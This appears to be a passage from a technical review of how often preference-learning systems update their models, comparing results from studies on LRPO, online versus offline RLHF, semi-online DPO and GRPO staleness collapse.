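Frequent updates have drawbacks besides the wait for people, and batches this large also limit how often the developer has to update the model. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) gives this as its reason for studying large batches instead of updates after every pair.

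These schedules date from 2022 to 2024 and may not describe current practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview, says that production systems repeatedly update their preference data and reward models, but its note on this names no laboratory and gives no batch sizes. As an alternative to human labels, it lists judgements by another language model, which are easier to scale but may carry over that model's biases.

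Much shorter intervals between updates are possible in principle. The algorithms in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* can adjust the policy after every 64 choices, but a simulator supplies those choices, so there is no wait for human annotators. With 50 human annotators and one minute per choice, each group of 64 would take two minutes, because 14 choices would have to wait for a second round. The 400 groups in one period of the paper's periodic method would then take 13.3 hours, compared with 8.5 hours if all 25,600 choices went out together. With 64 equally fast annotators, both schedules would take 6.7 hours. Groups of 64 would then add no labelling time, but the model would need 400 updates instead of one, and a single slow annotator could delay any of them.

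## Experiments on how often to update

The advantage of 400 small updates over one large one depends on how badly an agent learns when it acts on old labels. The regret theorem for LRPO shows that acting on old labels raises the regret bound by at most a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$, but it assumes a reward that is linear in known features. In experiments ranging from a simulated cart to language models with billions of parameters, infrequent updates do little harm in some cases and a great deal in others.

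### Thirty iterations on a simulated cart

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested RPO, LRPO and LRPO-OD on one task, balancing a pole on a cart in Nvidia's robot simulator Isaac Lab. A program, rather than people, generated the labels from the simulator's built-in reward.

Each run had 30 iterations. In every iteration, PPO trained the new policy for 30 steps, and the agent compared five 150-step trajectories from that policy with five from the comparator. A run could therefore use at most 150 labels. The lazy versions used $C = 1$ and $\lambda = 1$, and the researchers repeated every run with ten random seeds. As a benchmark, they trained a policy with PPO on the true reward, which used 4,915,200 reward values.

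All three algorithms came close to the benchmark. Surprisingly, LRPO-OD reached the highest reward even though it requested many fewer labels than the other two. Selection may have balanced the comparisons better, but with ten seeds and one task, the lead could also be due to chance. LRPO without selection can't save many labels, because it requests labels for every pair except those in a batch that is still open when the run ends.

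The pure-exploration versions, which centre their random draws at zero, also produced final policies that were competitive with the benchmark, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest labels. The policies these versions ran during training performed poorly, as the theory predicts.

The experiment tests only short delays, so it can't show what happens when an estimate leaves out thousands of labels. Suppose the reward has five features and the comparisons test them evenly. With $C = 1$, each batch then adds about 15 per cent to the data. Once the constant $\lambda$ no longer matters, the agent updates after every iteration up to the seventh, and the longest batch lasts four iterations, or 20 pairs. The agent updates 15 times in the run, compared with 30 for RPO.

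The researchers also didn't measure how much waiting the lazy versions save. A run took about 2 minutes and 50 seconds of computing on one machine, and the labels arrived instantly. With five human annotators who each need a minute per label, RPO would take 30 minutes, because they could label each iteration's pairs in parallel. In the five-feature example, LRPO would need twenty annotators to halve that time, and with five it would save almost no time.

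The agent also explored less widely than the theorem requires. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues set the radius of the random draws by hand, at about 1 in the first iteration and 3.4 in the last, instead of using the theoretical radius with its factor of $\sqrt\kappa$. They tried only $C = 1$, so the experiment doesn't test how regret grows with $C$. They acknowledge that simple control tasks with synthetic labels are a limited test, and suggest trying harder tasks with answers from people or language models.

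### Four schedules for a language model

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared four ways of training a language model on preferences. They started from a Gemma model with nine billion parameters that had already been trained on example responses. For each of up to 200,000 prompts, the model generated two responses and a simulated annotator chose between them. The annotator was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It sampled each choice according to the probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

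| Schedule | When a new model starts generating responses | Generating models over 200,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Never | 1 |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | 8 |
| Online | After every 64 labels | 3,125 |
| Information-directed exploration | After every 64 labels | 3,125 |

The researchers scored each trained model by its win rate, the average probability that the simulator would prefer its response to the starting model's on 1,000 prompts not used in training. Offline training improved as labels accumulated, but the other three schedules did much better. Information-directed exploration did best, needing fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues give no such ratio for periodic training or plain online training.

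They also project that the advantage will reach a factor of 1,000 at a million labels. This is an extrapolation, because it requires the offline curve at a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as the experiment had prompts for. They fit each curve with

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b},$$

where $w(n)$ is the win rate after $n$ labels, and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each schedule. If the advantage is exactly 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, then $b$ must be about 2.18 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline training. With a ratio of 1.8 instead, the advantage at a million labels would be about 230. A modest error in the fitted slopes would therefore change the projection several times over.

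### How much of the gain comes from frequency

Comparing offline with periodic training is the cleanest test of update frequency in the DeepMind study. Both schedules use the same type of reward model and the same update rules, and both train from the starting parameters. The main difference is that periodic training collects later responses with a better model. Asghari and colleagues report that the advantage of periodic training grows as the period gets shorter, but shorter periods also require training more models.

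Moving from periodic to online training changes much more than the update frequency. The online version keeps adjusting the same two models instead of training new ones. For each prompt, it generates sixteen responses, sends two at random to the annotator, and also trains on the two that the reward model ranks highest and lowest. It then updates again on 64 new prompts without requesting labels. Some of its advantage could come from this additional training.

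It also adds a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to the training signal for every response. In the researchers' tests, earlier online methods improved for a while and then declined sharply. Lowering the learning rate delayed the decline, and reverting to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results than the nudge. The best method they found without a reward model was only somewhat better than offline training. Frequent updates alone therefore don't explain how well the online schedule performed.

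Information-directed exploration updates exactly as often as plain online training. It adds an ensemble of 100 small networks that estimate how uncertain the reward model is. From the sixteen responses to each prompt, it picks the pair for which the networks' predictions of the likely choice differ most. Any improvement over plain online training therefore comes from choosing better pairs to compare, or from the changes to the reward model that make this possible, not from more frequent updates.

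Even with the online schedules, 64 annotators can work at once. At one minute per label, they would finish the 20,000 labels needed for online training in about 5.2 hours, compared with 52 hours for the 200,000 labels used in offline training. Offline labelling would be faster only with more than about 640 annotators.

### Changing only the refresh interval

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the refresh interval more closely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization and varied the number of training updates between refreshes of the model copy that generated responses. The latest model generated every response when the interval was 1, while the starting model generated them all in offline training.

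For mathematics problems, a program checked the answers and made each preference pair from a correct response and an incorrect one. For everyday instructions, a reward model scored several responses, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. The table gives percentage accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, a win rate on AlpacaEval and a score on Arena-Hard. In the last two tests, another language model judges the responses.

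| Updates between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| No refresh (offline) | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | Unstable | Unstable |
| 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| 5 | Not tested | Not tested | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |

On mathematics, refreshing the response-generating model every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it after each one. Each update used 64 prompts, so the model could generate response pairs for 6,400 prompts before its next refresh. Annotators could have labelled all of those pairs at the same time.

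The everyday instructions are closer to ordinary preference learning, and training on them needed much more frequent refreshes. With the chosen settings, training was too unstable to use at an interval of 100. At 32 prompts per update, the model would have gone through all 1,000 training prompts about three times between refreshes. At an interval of 10, or 320 prompts, the AlpacaEval result stayed close to that of fully online training, but the Arena-Hard score was more than seven points lower. Lanchantin and colleagues describe semi-online and online training as similar, which fits most of the results in their table but not the Arena-Hard score.

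Offline training did worse than every refreshed version on all four tests. On mathematics, the refreshed versions also updated the reference model, which direct preference optimization uses to keep the trained model from changing too far. On everyday instructions, the reference model stayed fixed in every version, so the gap of about 30 points on AlpacaEval is better evidence that refreshing matters.

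A few refreshes can provide most of the benefit. *PolicyLong* (2026), a study of training on very long texts, varied the number of stages in which the current model helps renew the training data, with the total amount of text fixed. Going from one stage to two raised the average score on a long-text benchmark by 1.18 points. The third and fourth stages helped further, but a fifth did not. The study used no preference labels, but its result resembles the bandit theory, in which pausing for feedback helps most the first few times.

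### When old samples make training collapse

Waiting longer between updates doesn't always cause a gradual loss in performance. Some recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several responses to each prompt and trains the model towards those that score above the group's average. A program usually checks the answers, so no annotators have to wait, but developers still prefer to update the generating model rarely because switching between generation and training takes time.

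Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, trained models for 4,096 updates with four refreshes, compared with 1,024 in a standard schedule. GRPO tracks how much the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) has changed since the model generated it. The standard version restricts updates on tokens whose probability has changed by more than 20 per cent. With so few refreshes, more and more tokens crossed this limit, and accuracy levelled off early. With a looser limit, accuracy rose strongly at first but later collapsed.

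They traced the collapse to responses that had scored below average. Training makes these responses less likely, until the model would almost never produce their opening tokens. The algorithm still adjusts the tokens that follow, even though the current model would hardly ever reach that point. The collapse did not occur when they left out a below-average response once one of its tokens had become extremely unlikely. With this correction, the schedule with four refreshes matched or beat the standard schedule on four of five models and cut training time by a factor of 1.53 on average.

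*Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* (2026) uses the term "staleness cliff" for a failure that appears only late in a refresh interval. With an interval of 192 updates, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model began to deteriorate about 120 updates after a refresh. Generating responses at a lower temperature, which makes them less random, delayed this to about 180 updates. A smaller model reached the same final accuracy, 85.7 per cent, with an interval of 192 at the lower temperature as with an interval of 96 at the original temperature. Lowering the learning rate also avoided the cliff, but final accuracy was 3 to 7 points lower.

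The longest safe interval therefore depends on the training method as well as on the task. A team that tests an interval of 100 updates and finds no loss can't assume that 150 will be almost as good.

### Why the theory can allow a large loss

LRPO's regret bound rises by a factor of only 1.41 when $C = 1$, whereas the DeepMind study found a tenfold difference in labels, so the two figures measure different things. Suppose a learner's shortfall from the best possible performance falls as $n^{-b}$ after $n$ labels. To make up for a shortfall that is $f$ times as large, it needs $f^{1/b}$ times as many labels. The regret theorem corresponds to $b = 0.5$, where a factor of 1.41 requires twice as many labels. If $b$ were 0.1, the same factor would require 32 times as many, and a factor of 1.26 would be enough for a tenfold difference. If $b$ were 0.1 in the curve that Asghari and colleagues fit,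 ten times as many labels would raise a win rate of 70 per cent to only 76 per cent.

The theorem also doesn't show that long fixed batches are safe. Suppose a reward has 1,000 features and the comparisons test them evenly. With $C = 1$, the determinant rule would end a batch at about 14 pairs if it began after 20,000 labels, and at about 124 pairs if it began after 179,200. Groups of 64 are about this size, but a period of 25,600 labels is about 200 times the larger limit.

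Breaking the rule removes the guarantee but does not necessarily do much harm. In the same example, the last 25,600 of 204,800 labels would reduce the estimated uncertainty in each direction by less than 7 per cent. Missing labels alone are therefore unlikely to cause a large loss late in a run.

A more likely cause is that the model keeps generating the same kind of responses. Offline training takes all its responses from the starting model, whereas LRPO trains a new policy in every round. If the reward is truly linear, the agent can still learn about good trajectories from comparisons of poor ones. In the cart example, the weight on force is the same whether or not the pole falls. A neural reward model may not transfer as well, as Meta's experience with Llama 2 suggests.

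An old comparator can also be harmful when every label arrives immediately, because a mediocre comparator loses almost every comparison. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) prove how much a learner can lose if it updates after each label but always takes one of the two responses from the starting policy. In their example, one option is worth 10, another 8 and a third 0, and the starting policy nearly always picks the third. If it picks each good option only once in 11,000 tries, the learner can lose at least 0.01 per round for about 11,000 rounds. The proof guarantees this only with a probability of at least 1/64, but it shows that frequent updates don't help if the comparisons stay uninformative.

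*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* compares two ways of choosing which models generate the pair of responses, over three iterations of training. The final average reward was 0.21 and the win rate 92.5 per cent when both responses came from the current model. The reward was −2.63 and the win rate 91.7 per cent when one response came from the previous iteration's model and the other from the starting model. Because the test changes the source of both responses at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of the comparator's age.

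Using the latest model for both responses can also fail. Li and Yan construct another example in which such a learner keeps comparing two poor options with each other because it is uncertain how they compare with a third, the best option, which it almost never tries. It can lose at least 0.5 per round over a period that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. LRPO differs from both learners in that it renews its comparator with every batch and explores with random weights.

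The theory also assumes an RL oracle, which language model training doesn't have. Such training changes the model in small steps, often using responses from an earlier version. The collapses that Tian and colleagues studied occur during these steps, so they can happen even when the reward is known exactly. The regret theorem has no term for them.
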